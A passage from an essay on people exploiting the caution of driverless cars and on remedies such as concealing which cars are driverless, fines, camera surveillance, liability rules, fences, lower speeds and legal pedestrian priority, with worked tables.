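The experiment did not test whether people can do the same. A pedestrian sees an approaching car from the front for a few seconds, whereas the software followed each car for at least five seconds. The result also covers only one make of driving software, in a simulator.

Even if pedestrians could tell driverless cars from human-driven ones as well as the software can, concealment could still protect the driverless cars. Suppose again that human drivers fail to stop one time in 50, that driverless cars always stop, and that pedestrians identify both kinds equally well. The table shows the chance that a car they take to be driverless will fail to stop.

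| Share of cars that are driverless | If pedestrians are right 80% of the time | If they are right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.14% |

Only the last figure is below the 0.2% at which stepping out becomes worthwhile. When driverless cars are rare, enough of the cars that pedestrians take for driverless have a human driver that stepping out isn't worthwhile. This protection weakens as driverless cars become more common, which is also when exploitation would disrupt traffic most.

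Concealing whether a car is driverless works by keeping people afraid of human drivers, but it also takes useful information away from everybody else. For example, a police officer directing traffic by hand needs to know whether there is a driver to see the signals. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a November 2026 recall partly concerned how the cars handled junctions where a person directs traffic.

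### Fines and cameras

A city could leave the cars as they are and fine people who force them to stop. The rule for small penalties applies here too. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the fine must be worth more than 200 units.

If a unit is worth about a second, a fine of 200 units equals 200 seconds, or only $1.11 to someone who values her time at $20 an hour. The fine has to be much larger when people save more time or are rarely caught.

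| Time saved by stepping out | Smallest fine if 1 in 100 is caught | Smallest fine if 1 in 10,000 is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | $1.11 | $111 |
| 30 seconds | $17 | $1,667 |

In principle, then, fairly ordinary fines could deter people from saving a couple of seconds, but few cities could charge $1,667 for crossing a road. People must also believe that they could be caught. A visible officer may deter more people than we would expect from the arithmetic, though cities can't put one on every corner. In Şahin and colleagues' pizza game, an officer who intervened only half the time cut crossing by more than half.

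Robotaxis already carry cameras that could film nearly every forced stop. If the police received all of these recordings and could identify everyone in them, even a fine of a few cents would remove the gain from forcing a stop. With less complete surveillance, the fine would have to be larger. But the cameras also film everyone who waits at the kerb, and some of the San Franciscans who wrote to California's regulator about robotaxis have already objected to being filmed.

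Drivers are easier to identify than pedestrians because their cars have number plates. To fine pedestrians, a city would need something like face recognition, which Camara and Fox say Shenzhen in China has reportedly tried using to send fines to jaywalkers. They add that European data protection law would make it harder to build models of how individual pedestrians behave. A city could fine Rojas using only her number plate, and she has a clear duty to wait her turn, so I think fines are a better remedy for drivers than for pedestrians.

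### Who pays after a crash

Courts can also influence how people drive by deciding who pays for a crash. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models this as a game with three levels. A lawmaker first sets standards of care for human drivers and for driverless cars. A manufacturer then decides how much to spend on sensors, which determines how careful its cars are. Finally, each driver decides how much care to take when she meets a driverless car, trying to minimize the effort of being careful plus her share of the expected loss from a crash.

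Under comparative negligence, the court divides the loss according to how careful each side was. In the model,

driver's share = *k* × *c*ₐ / (*k* × *c*ₐ + *c*ₕ)

where *c*ₐ is the car's care, *c*ₕ is the driver's, and *k* is the standard for drivers divided by the standard for driverless cars. If the car's care is 4, the driver's is 2 and the standards are equal, she pays two-thirds of the loss. If she raises her care to 4, she pays half. If instead the lawmaker makes the standard for drivers twice as strict as the one for cars, she pays 80%.

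Di and colleagues' simulations suggest that drivers may take less care if they think the road has become safer. Economists call this moral hazard. The paper concludes that a well-designed liability rule is crucial for getting the full benefit of the technology.

A simple version with invented numbers shows how much the law can achieve. Suppose each unit of care costs the driver 1, and the expected loss from a crash is 100 / (*c*ₐ × *c*ₕ). The table gives the level of care that minimizes her total cost.

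| Car's care | Driver's care if the standards are equal | Driver's care if she pays for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the car's care rises from 4 to 10, a driver under equal standards reduces hers from 4.3 to 3.1. This offsets about a quarter of the expected fall in crash losses. Making her pay for every crash would raise her care only to 3.2, because there are now fewer crashes to pay for. That level also minimizes the combined cost of her care and crashes. On these numbers, most of the drop in care is a reasonable response to a safer car, and the law can correct only a small part of it.

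The model assumes that drivers know when they are dealing with a driverless car and that their care around it doesn't affect their care around other people, so it leaves out any habits that carry over. Liability also does nothing about forced stops that end safely, because Rojas pays nothing when a Waymo brakes in time, however strict the rule.

Di and colleagues note that an aggressive car exposes its maker to heavier penalties after an accident, while a very cautious one may make human drivers careless. A lawmaker who is much stricter with manufacturers than with drivers could therefore encourage manufacturers to build cars with the caution that people exploit.

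### Changing the street

Fences and footbridges prevent people from stepping out, whatever they believe about the cars. But people who walk would bear most of the inconvenience. Someone who has to walk 100 metres to a crossing and 100 metres back on the other side loses almost two and a half minutes, probably much more than passengers lose when their taxi brakes for her. Fences also don't stop drivers from cutting in.

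Lower speeds shift the burden to people in vehicles, whose trips take 37 seconds longer per kilometre of clear road at 20 mph than at 30 mph. With the response time and braking used above, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 mph and 9.5 metres from 20 mph. At the lower speed, it can therefore stop for some people who step out too late for it to avoid hitting them at 30 mph. Slower cars are also less frightening, so people may step out in front of them more often. If they do, a lower limit would reduce injuries without reducing forced stops, and forced stops might even increase. A city that cares mainly about injuries should accept that result, but a taxi company might not.

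The remaining option is to let pedestrians go first. This is closest to the first of Millard-Ball's three futures, in which people on foot cross where they like. Taxis could still serve the edges of a busy centre, but passengers who cannot walk far would lose more than others unless the city kept a few protected routes open.

### Is it wrong to go first?

People who expect pedestrians to take advantage of cautious cars can disagree about whether it matters. Hansen thinks robotaxis may do well in suburbs and in towns with few pedestrians, but that pedestrians will take the right of way from them in places as crowded as Manhattan, so developers will have to rethink the size of their market. Millard-Ball told Hansen that he likes autonomous vehicles "to the extent that they will nudge cities" towards being good places to walk and cycle. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine,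 describes a possible future of gridlock for the cars and near-complete freedom of movement for people on foot, and suggests this might restore rights pedestrians once had.

On this view, cars have dominated the street largely because they are dangerous, and their owners have no right to keep an advantage that rests on fear. Pedestrians who cross freely in front of driverless cars are taking back space they gave up only to avoid being killed.

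Şahin and colleagues, however, worry that frequent rule-breaking around driverless cars could weaken the rules of priority for everyone, including people who have never taken advantage of a machine.

I find the second argument convincing for drivers but much less so for pedestrians. Rojas gains by going out of turn only because the other drivers wait. If every driver at her junction did the same, none of them would get through sooner, and the junction would be more dangerous. Pedestrians would still save time if they all crossed freely, though people in cars would lose it. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many people are walking, how many are riding and how long each group is delayed, and a city can reasonably decide it either way.

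A city that wants pedestrians to go first can give them priority by law on particular streets, rather than leave the decision to whoever is boldest. Timid pedestrians would then benefit as much as bold ones. Pedestrians who stepped out there would have the right of way, so they would no longer be forcing a stop, and engineers would know to expect them when preparing the safety case.
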